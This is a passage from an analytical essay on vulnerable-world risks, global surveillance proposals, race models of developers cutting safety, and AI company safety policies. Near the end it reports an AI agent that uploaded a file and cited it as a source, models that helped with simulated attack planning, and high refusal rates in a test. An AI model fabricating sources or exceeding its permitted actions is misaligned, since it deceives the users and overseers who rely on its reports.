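Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change what people want, police individuals far more effectively, or govern the whole world far more effectively. He thinks the first two can help only a little.

Giving up technological development altogether would mean stopping invention nearly everywhere. He considers this unrealistic, and so harmful that he would count it as an existential catastrophe in its own right. He does favor giving up some narrow lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for making bombs easier to build. He would also slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, an approach called differential technological development. Both measures could delay the danger, but neither solves the problem if attack keeps its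 advantage over defense however far technology advances. Dertouzos's objection to Joy, that people are bad at judging technologies in advance, applies here too, since Szilard's walk didn't look like weapons work.

Changing motives is also unpromising for Type-1 dangers. In the table, halving the motive cuts the ten-year risk from 63 to 39 percent. Bostrom expected halving the apocalyptic residual to reduce the risk much less, by perhaps 5 or 10 percent, because he was thinking of an invention nobody has seen yet. Devastating civilization with it might take one attacker or thousands. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the original number would have been enough and the remaining half is too few, which is unlikely when the number required is so uncertain.

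He was more hopeful about states, since there are so few of them. Two nuclear powers with relations like those between Finland and Sweden would have little to fear from a first-strike weapon. For harms that everyone contributes to, he guessed that half the world's people would take a damaging action to save themselves less than 1 percent of their income.

### Watching everyone

That leaves policing and government. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after an old prison design in which a guard could see every inmate. His names for its parts are deliberately Orwellian. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI analyzes the recordings as they come in. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can ask the wearer to explain, or send police or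 a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and other people watch the officers.

He calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover everyone on Earth for less than 1 percent of world output. With today's population, that is a little over $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a price at which the system would be affordable, not an estimate of what the parts and staff would cost. He also thought the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. These figures don't include the burden on people of living under it.

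Even a very accurate system would raise many false alarms. Suppose again that one person in a million would kill as many others as possible. A system that caught all 8,000 of them but wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 would also flag about 800,000 innocent people, a hundred for each real plotter. These errors would matter little if the officer only asked a question, but Bostrom also discusses locking people up in advance. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people to stop one attacker.

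Policing within countries would not be enough if one country opted out. A state that refused to monitor its citizens because it valued their privacy would, in this respect, be like a failed state that shelters pirates. So he thinks some dangers would also require a global authority able to compel every state, and "safe first strike" would require one in any case. In theory, a single dominant superpower could serve as that authority.

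The most contentious part of Bostrom's argument is that the system might have to exist before a black ball appears, perhaps on standby. He doubts that waiting until then to build it would work. Both sides in the Cold War knew that they might be annihilated, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. Some dangers might also leave only days to act, for instance if a blogger noticed that last week's laboratory result could help anyone cause mass destruction.

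His near-term suggestions are much milder. They include background checks in certain laboratories, better tracking of key equipment, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

### Is the protection a catastrophe too?

Critics made this objection to Joy long before Bostrom wrote. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More called worldwide relinquishment a utopian fantasy because billions of people would never agree to it. He said that enforcing relinquishment would turn the fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". He also expected enforcement to fail, leaving the most dangerous technologies with the people least inclined to obey.

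In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a world surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk, perhaps a larger one than the risks it guards against. States have come closest to Bostrom's threshold so far. By Tabarrok's figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 percent of Cambodia's. Any government has to stay in power to do its job, and one that controlled everyone this tightly would face enormous resentment. It would therefore have reasons to crush dissent, blame scapegoats and hold back any invention that might create rivals.

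Tabarrok adds that such a state would seek out black balls. It would want nuclear weapons to deter rebellion, and it would need an AI that receives what nearly everyone sees and hears and can dispatch armed officers. It would also delay research that might produce antidotes. He doubts that a world government would use its power well, given that existing governments subsidize fossil fuels even where they could easily stop.

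No world state has ever existed, so his historical examples are only indirect evidence about one. A world state would have no foreign enemies, which removes one common reason for mass killing. But if it began killing its own people, no other country could invade and remove it from power, as Vietnam did to the Khmer Rouge in 1979.

In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), the libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer presents the case for an intrusive state as an argument against liberty that he finds hard to answer. He reasons that as technology becomes more powerful and cheaper to use, it will eventually let one person destroy everything, and among 8 billion people somebody will want to. He estimates that about 100 trillion people have yet to live if humanity would otherwise last a million years, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives.

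Huemer adds that any monitoring would have to apply especially to government officials. When a commenter objected that states are an existential risk too, he agreed, but replied that this leaves open what to do about dangerous individuals. He ended his list of solutions with a blank and asked readers to fill it in.

Bostrom answers the charge of tyranny by saying that if the world is vulnerable in certain ways, only much stronger policing and global governance would give general protection, but that he is not recommending them. He lists the dangers himself, including despots safe from rebellion and a world government that nobody could ever replace, and says he offers no judgment about the overall balance. He writes that the strength of the reason for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

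A reader of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* defended Bostrom on these grounds, and Tabarrok replied that even the conditional is false, because very good vaccines or protective equipment could also stop an engineered plague. That is a fair point about plagues, but vaccines help only if they arrive in time.

The conditional is also a weaker defense for Bostrom than it seems, because he says the system has to exist before the black ball appears. People must therefore decide whether to build it without knowing whether they will ever need it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone invents a black-ball technology this century, and that universal monitoring would prevent four out of five of the resulting disasters. Monitoring would then cut the risk of disaster by 8 percentage points, but it would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of an equally bad and permanent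 tyranny by more than that. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk. But milder measures, such as screening DNA orders, add almost nothing to the risk of tyranny, and Tabarrok accepts that a moderate increase in policing of the riskiest technologies could be worthwhile.

### Surveillance with limits, and a map of the urn

Nielsen asks whether surveillance has to be oppressive, and proposes looking for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have now. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, using mathematical proof where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, yet seems to do much less harm. He adds that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight,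 have rarely divided the work among parties with different motives, and have often faced no competition. He finds this encouraging because it means designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements.

Bostrom suggests a similar system that would operate only when several independent parties consent and would show each official only what they need to see. Neither proposal includes a detailed design. The comparison with Apple is also weaker than it looks, because Apple has competitors, answers to courts and can't arrest anyone. Nielsen himself says that surveillance tends toward monopoly. A global system would need internal checks with the same effect, and the people running it would have many opportunities to weaken them.

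In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, like the "tech trees" in strategy games that show which inventions lead to which. Researchers could then mark the dangerous branches and avoid them. He compares this to repairing a car. A driver who knows nothing about engines might despair at the thousands of parts, but a mechanic knows roughly how they fit together and which ones tend to fail.

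Ćirković answers the objection that technology is too complex to map by arguing that experts have often called things impossible shortly before someone did them. He cites Orville Wright, who said that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris. But this example also counts against him, because an inventor of the airplane misjudged where airplanes would lead. A mechanic works on cars that other people have designed and taken apart many times, and nobody has done that with future technologies. A good map of catastrophic inventions would also be extremely useful to anyone who wanted to build them. Partial maps of well-understood areas, with restricted access to the details, seem more practical.

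Ćirković also proposes that totalitarianism turns some people into would-be destroyers. He names the idea after Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth years after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. If he is right, surveillance could increase the danger it is meant to prevent. A system that cut access to dangerous technology tenfold but made people ten times more likely to attack would leave the risk unchanged. His main illustration is a work of fiction, though, so the size of this effect is unknown.

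### What evidence could bear on the hypothesis

Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that even if the default condition persists, people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable. He says he implicitly believed this for most of his life, and that many technologists treat it as obvious without arguing for it. He also sees a range of positions between the two views.

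No experiment could settle the matter, because both hypotheses concern every technology that anyone might invent. A cheap doomsday device would be strong evidence against a friendly world, but Nielsen observes that even this would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable.

Civilization's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose 5,000 people had the means to cause a catastrophe for ten years. If each had a 1 in 17,000 chance per year of causing one, the probability of getting through the decade without a catastrophe would still be 5 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore could not rule out a risk about 60 times the one-in-a-million figure in the table.

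Nielsen also disputes the related argument that if something terrible were easy, it would already have happened by chance. He replies that chance produces very few of the possible arrangements of matter, while a person who understands the subject can search in the right place. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium dust, each grain protected by a thin coating. Nobody there would ever have seen a fire. Once its inhabitants learned enough chemistry, one of them could make a little oxygen and a spark and set the whole surface alight. He hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a world could be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it.

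In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar.

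This is a good reason to doubt that the danger has been growing steadily, but it is weaker evidence against a sudden jump, which is what a black ball would be. Before 1945, for example, a chart of the most energy anyone had released from a kilogram of material would have shown no sign of the jump that came with the atomic bomb.

Some people see our failure to detect aliens as evidence that civilizations tend to destroy themselves with such inventions. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, calculated that human civilization has a 50% chance of surviving a period of decades to centuries, given how many people publish research in the relevant biology. If half of all civilizations die out in each such period, only about one in 10²⁴ remains after 80 periods, which could explain why nobody has detected any. But intelligent life might instead be very rare,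 which would explain the lack of detections equally well.

Evidence about particular technologies is much more useful. Researchers can count the people who have a dangerous skill, measure what equipment costs, and test how far novices get with help, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial. They can also check whether defenses work. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, stresses that whether an invention is ruinous depends partly on what defenses people already have, such as immunity to a germ or a working missile shield. He still thinks that cheap recipes for catastrophe will probably be found if discovery continues under present institutions, and that some might defeat any defense. He says this view rests largely on intuition. He suspects that physicists and chemists have often seen nature behave in unexpected ways while economists have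 not, so the two groups find different answers obvious.

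## How competition leads developers to accept more risk

Companies that develop dangerous technology mostly want to make money, and a disaster would hurt them too, but they can still take risks that are far too high for everyone else. Joy thought an arms race over genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might be the greatest risk, because such races are very hard to end. He noted that, unlike during the Manhattan Project, no wartime enemy was forcing anyone to hurry. He instead blamed people's habits and desires, the economic system and "our competitive need to know".

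Economists and philosophers have built simple models of how competition could lead developers to accept more risk. A company may do so because it doesn't have to pay for most of the harm it causes, because it cuts corners to finish before its rivals, or because it is the one company that misjudges the danger. These problems can occur separately, and a remedy for one sometimes makes another worse.

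### When the damage exceeds what a company owns

Suppose a company expects to earn $10 million from a new product that has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster. The disaster would cost the world $1 billion, but the company can lose at most its own capital of $5 million. It therefore expects to gain 10 − 0.02 × 5, or $9.9 million. The world as a whole expects 10 − 0.02 × 1,000, a loss of $10 million. The company goes ahead, although everyone together would be better off if it didn't. (This leaves out any benefit to customers beyond the price they pay, which would have to exceed $10 million to change the answer.)

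Economists call the harm to others an externality. This harm doesn't depend on competition, since a company with no rivals would do the same calculation.

The usual remedy is liability. Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Suppose a product would earn $10 million but has a 2 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage. A company that had to pay the full amount would expect to lose $10 million overall, so it would drop the product. But a court can't collect more than the company owns. Liability therefore deters only a company with more than $500 million, the point at which the expected payment exceeds the profit. A company with $5 million can ignore 99.5 percent of the damage because it could never pay for it.

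Joy cited an argument about liability from *Regulating Nanotechnology Development* (Forrest, 1989), a paper for a law and technology course at MIT. Forrest argued that strict liability should in theory stop anyone from developing nanotechnology, because no developer could pay for destroying the biosphere. Forrest added that if civilization were gone, nobody would be left to collect damages.

In practice, a limit on what a company can lose has the opposite effect from the one in Forrest's theory. Once a developer's liability exceeds its assets, it has nothing more to lose, even if it would owe the value of the whole biosphere. Forrest also wrote that such a large potential liability would ensure "significant caution", but bankruptcy limits how much caution it can produce. He proposed that a government agency enforce safety standards and station inspectors at the most important laboratories.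 Supervision would be strictest between the first assembler and the first sealed laboratories for testing assemblers, and would relax after that.

Compulsory insurance could help with moderate-sized disasters. An insurer would have to charge at least $20 million to cover the product in the example, so the company would abandon the product. But no insurer could pay for a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people.

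### Why one careful company changes little

Suppose ten companies each develop a product like this one, and each has a separate 2 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 18.3 percent. If one company spends $4 million on precautions that reduce its own risk to 0.5 percent, its expected profit falls from $9.9 million to about $6 million, while the overall risk falls only to 17 percent. If all ten companies took the same precautions, the overall risk would fall to 4.9 percent.

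The $4 million the careful company spends on precautions still reduces the expected damage by $15 million, but almost none of that benefit goes to the company. If the precautions also took an extra year, a rival might win its customers. The company would then lose most of its remaining profit, and the customers would be buying from a less careful company.

### A race to be first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled this pressure to hurry. They had AI in mind, but the model can describe any race in which arriving first brings a large advantage. It works like this:

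1. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
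5. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is *enmity*. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams compete with µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, and because winning is worth 1, it gains about 0.01. The extra danger matters only if that team wins, which happens about half the time, so it lowers its expected payoff by about 0.005. The team therefore gains overall by reducing safety, and the other team has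 the same reason to do so.

The teams stop cutting safety at s = 0.5. Cutting another 0.01 would still raise a team's chance of winning by 0.01, but winning is now worth only 0.5, so the gain and the loss from added risk are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is 50 percent, and each team expects 0.25, half what it would expect if both had stayed safe.

In general, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability choose s = µ / (e × n), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. They produce these chances of disaster:

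| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Less enmity reduces the risk in every case. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1 percent to 0.5 percent. Only weak teams take chances then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

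The paper's most surprising result is that knowing rivals' capabilities makes disaster more likely. When every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e. With e = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. Teams that don't know how close the race is have less reason to cut back on safety.

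These percentages are useful for comparing situations, but they aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure µ or e for a real industry. The model also assumes that each team chooses its safety level once and can't adjust it after seeing what the others do.

### Luck, and safety research that increases the risk

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states for a dangerous military technology. If their performance levels are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability exp(m × k₁) / [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)], where m measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.5 wins 62 percent of the time when m is 1 and more than 99 percent when m is 10.

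Races are usually more dangerous when small leads are more decisive, because a small gain in speed is worth more. Luck also changes the result about information. When capabilities are public, two states may learn that they are close, which makes them reckless, or that they are far apart, which lets them relax. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are highly decisive. The history of the first atomic bomb fits this finding well. Fear of a German bomb drove the American project, and Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

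*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that choose between using a technology now and waiting until they understand it better. In the model, when rivals are very hostile, a state slightly behind the leader may risk using an unsafe version. In that case, the shared risk falls if it catches up. When hostility is moderate, or the state behind is too weak to have much chance, it uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so helping it catch up would increase the danger.

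They also found that safety research can backfire. Suppose a state has a powerful weapon with a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a weaker one with a 2 percent chance. It might consider the powerful weapon too dangerous and deploy the weaker one. If researchers then reduced the powerful weapon's risk to 8 percent, the state might switch to it, and the risk of disaster would rise from 2 to 8 percent. Economists call this risk compensation. It doesn't always happen, and once a technology is safe enough that states would use it anyway, further improvements make everyone safer.

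*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leading state shares other discoveries in return. In some circumstances, both sides keep the bargain without outside enforcement because each gains more from it than from racing.

### Rivals who can watch and respond

Firms that compete for years can react to one another, which may allow them to hold back together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can each speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, but the firms can advance faster. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

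Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced, and by 5 percent if both paced, meaning they slowed down so that safety work could keep up. Once racing adds more than about a 5 percent yearly risk of disaster, both would be better off pacing. A risk just above that level isn't enough to make them pace, because each would still like to get ahead while the other holds back. Fudenberg and Koh found that the firms race when the risk is low and pace when it is high. In between, either pattern can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

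*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay from 2026, disputes the claim that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is best whatever the others do. It lets readers enter their own probability of doom. To see why that probability matters, suppose two labs would split a prize worth 1 if both held back, while a lab that raced alone would win all of it unless it caused a disaster. Racing alone beats holding back only if the chance of disaster is below 50 percent. If a disaster would also cause the lab a loss as large as the prize, the limit is 25 percent. Above the limit, each lab would rather hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

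Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The 2013 paper found that ignorance was safest, but teams in its model make a single choice, so knowing about a rival can only change how many corners they cut. When firms can respond to each other, knowing about a rival also lets them catch it cheating.

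*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe shared by all racers gives none of them a reason to wait, however terrible it would be. If there is a 10 percent chance of disaster whoever goes first, a lab faces that 10 percent whether it wins or loses, so only the prize affects its choice. This is correct if the rival is certain to go ahead and would pose the same risk as the lab. But if a lab's waiting makes its rival more likely to wait too, waiting reduces the chance of catastrophe, which gives the lab a reason to wait.

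### More firms, and rules with side effects

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, adding firms shifts the industry's resources toward speed and raises the risk of doom. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

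Racing can be rational even when the winner expects a loss. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance of a disaster in which every firm, racing or not, loses 10, and otherwise the winner gains 10. The winner expects 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10, or −2, but a firm that stays out expects −6. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, explains that this could be why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in the race. A rule that bound every firm would relieve the pressure on each to race.

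One firm's restraint also looks more promising here than in the example of the ten companies. If a firm can convince its rivals that it is committed to going slowly, they slow down too. But a firm that is losing customers has a strong reason to abandon that commitment, so rivals may doubt it.

In this model, limiting each firm's resources, for instance by restricting its computing power, always delays AGI but doesn't always make it safer. Extra resources increase the risk of doom when there are many firms, but when there are only a few, they can let firms put more into safety as well as speed, so taking them away can raise the risk. A government that restricted computing power without knowing which case applied could therefore do harm.

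Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much of the labs' haste comes from the race and how much from the externality. In his main scenario, three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top experts in every field, and they run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1 percent risk.

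Under Gan's assumptions, a month's delay reduces the value of what a lab expects to win by about 0.25 percent, because the win comes later. A single developer that bore all the risk would therefore speed up only until saving another month added 0.25 percentage points of risk. Each of three competing labs counts only a third of the risk it adds, so it would accept 0.75 points. But at full speed, each month saved adds 8.3 points. Impatience and disregard for the risk to others are too weak to explain such a fast pace, so Gan attributes the rest to the contest for first place.

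If the risk at full speed were 75 percent, removing the contest but keeping the externality would close over 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent, it would close 69 percent of the gap. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the externality is removed first. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest's share is 65 percent when the risk at full speed is 75 percent, and 44 percent when it is 25 percent.

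These figures depend heavily on how Gan set up the calculation. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. He therefore attributes to the contest whatever the other two forces can't explain. If full-speed development took less than about 13 months, or carried less than about a 12 percent risk, no contest, however strong, would produce the pace he assumed.

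The model is still useful for assessing remedies. In it, requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety would cut the risk only from 75 to 53.6 percent, because the labs would keep racing. If a single lab adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow down too, but not to that pace.

### Racing in the laboratory

All of this is theory, and experiments on such races are rare. In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people repeatedly chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. But the more often players chose Unsafe, the greater their risk of a setback if they won or tied. This risk could reach at most 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the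 group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that a person's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent.

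The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants. In their fullest analyses, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 80 to 90 percent higher if the player's rival had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but that evidence is weaker because the effect of being ahead was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another.

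The researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions failed, so other researchers should test the patterns again. The experiment had no group that worked without a rival, so it can't show that competition itself made people reckless. Each player also risked only their own winnings, whereas the main worry about AI and engineered disease is harm to everyone else.

### Ten well-meaning labs

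Suppose now that nobody is racing or cares about profit. Ten laboratories have each learned how to do a dangerous experiment, and each will go ahead only if it believes the experiment would benefit the world. In fact it would do harm. If each lab independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it would be beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

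*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named the problem that arises when many well-meaning people can each take a risky action alone. Even if each person is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them will grows with their number. In one of the paper's examples, Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

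Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, a lab that is alone in wanting to proceed has some evidence that it is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much more cautious it should be in one simple case. If there is only one lab, it should go ahead if it estimates that the benefit is above zero. If there are two, each should require an estimated benefit of at least 0.54 times the typical size of a lab's error, and if there are four, a benefit at least as large as that error.

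Labs can also share their evidence or take a vote. If the ten labs voted and all accepted the result, the chance of a mistaken majority would be about 0.015 percent. Both that figure and the 65 percent depend on the labs' judgments being independent. If all ten relied on the same flawed study, they would be right or wrong together, and both figures would be 10 percent.

The same arithmetic can also lead to too much caution. If a beneficial project needs approval from ten committees, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will block it. Giving more people a veto is therefore a poor remedy unless mistaken approvals are much worse than mistaken refusals, as they would be with an experiment that could start a pandemic.

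Bostrom and his co-authors admit that history gives their principle of conformity mixed support, since much progress has come from people who defied their peers. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War though most of his colleagues with access presumably would not have. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this admission. But people may remember the successful mavericks better than the failures. An unpopular scientific theory can also be published and later proved wrong with little harm, whereas releasing a new germ may do permanent damage.

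*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes a plausible case that the unilateralist's curse mainly affects people who ignore their own fallibility. But competition makes it harder for developers to act on an awareness that they could be wrong. A lab that pauses to ask its rivals what they think reveals what it is working on and may fall behind.

### When the assumptions fail

The race models mostly assume that the winner takes nearly everything. This is more plausible for a patent or a decisive weapon than for restaurants, since hundreds of them can make a living in one city. Companies could also reduce the loser's disadvantage by agreeing in advance to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the 2013 race model to study such an agreement. In the two-team example, if the loser valued a rival's safe success half as much as its own, enmity would be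 0.5, and teams that knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, would both choose complete safety.

The models also assume that safety slows development. But careful work is sometimes faster, because a team that finds a fault early has less to rebuild later. Customers may also pay more for a safer product. Forrest expected this to be a powerful incentive once buyers had quick access to accurate information, though he wasn't sure how much they would care about safety compared with other features. The incentive would be strongest for products that endanger their own users, such as cars or medicines, and much weaker when the risk falls on strangers, such as people who could be infected by a laboratory leak.

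Finally, most of the models assume that a disaster harms everyone. If it harms only the company that caused it, or that company can pay for all the damage, there is no externality and liability can work well. Competitors may also learn from the failure. Bearing the full loss doesn't guarantee caution, though, since people in the laboratory race often took risks that threatened only themselves. Others can carry on after a company ruins only itself, but they might not survive an engineered pandemic or an AI that nobody can control.

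## Whether competing companies are more dangerous than states or a single developer

The race models apply equally well to companies and armies, as long as each gains by finishing first. Joy objected partly because the racers were companies. He wrote that the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the 20th century came largely from government laboratories, while genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were "being developed almost exclusively by corporate enterprises". He thought financial incentives and competitive pressure drove these companies, and wrote that there is "no profit in publicizing the dangers".

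Joy exaggerated the corporate share of this research even in 2000. That June, a publicly funded project and the company Celera jointly announced draft sequences of the human genome. Much of the riskiest research on germs still takes place in universities and government laboratories. But his claim has four testable parts: companies hide dangers, they cut safety under pressure from rivals, they spread a technology faster than governments would, and nobody can separate its commercial uses from its military ones. To show that competing companies are especially dangerous, he would also have to compare them with rival states, a single company without rivals, and a single public or international project.

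### Do companies hide dangers?

AI companies have often been slow to report problems. In September 2026 OpenAI described six previously unreported incidents involving its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. One had happened 11 months earlier. A model that couldn't find a source for its answer uploaded a file to a file-hosting service and tried to cite it. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also recently reported incidents months late.

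Competition gives companies an extra reason for secrecy. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a California law that requires AI developers to reveal their training data. xAI argued that the data are valuable because they aren't public, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

However, governments with no commercial rivals also hide dangers. In 1983 Soviet engineers found that lowering the control rods of a Chernobyl-type reactor, which should shut it down, could briefly increase its power. The designers didn't fix the flaw, and the operating instructions didn't warn about it. The flaw contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl three years later.

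Joy was also wrong that nobody profits from publicizing dangers, because a company's rivals can. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes how the two companies tested each other's models in August 2025. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models readily helped with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks and design biological weapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time in an accuracy test. A developer with no rivals would have nobody with the same skills and motive to look for its faults.

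### What the companies' policies say about rivals

The companies' own policies are evidence that competition affects safety. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with highly dangerous abilities. But OpenAI may lower its requirements if it confirms that a rival has released such a model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

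How reasonable this is depends on the danger. Someone who wants help making a weapon will use whichever model refuses least, so once a rival's model helps freely, OpenAI's refusals protect few people. But if the danger is that a company will lose control of its own model, a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's model any safer.

Suppose a careless company has a 5 percent chance of losing control of its model, and four careful companies each have an independent 1 percent chance. If the careful companies relax and their chances rise to 2 percent, each might call its own increase small, but together they raise the chance of at least one loss of control from 8.7 to 12.4 percent.

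Because OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival, it can lower its standards in response to the rival's but can't fall below them. If every company kept to the same rule, none could lower its standards first. In practice, the least careful company can lead the others to lower theirs.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

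The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

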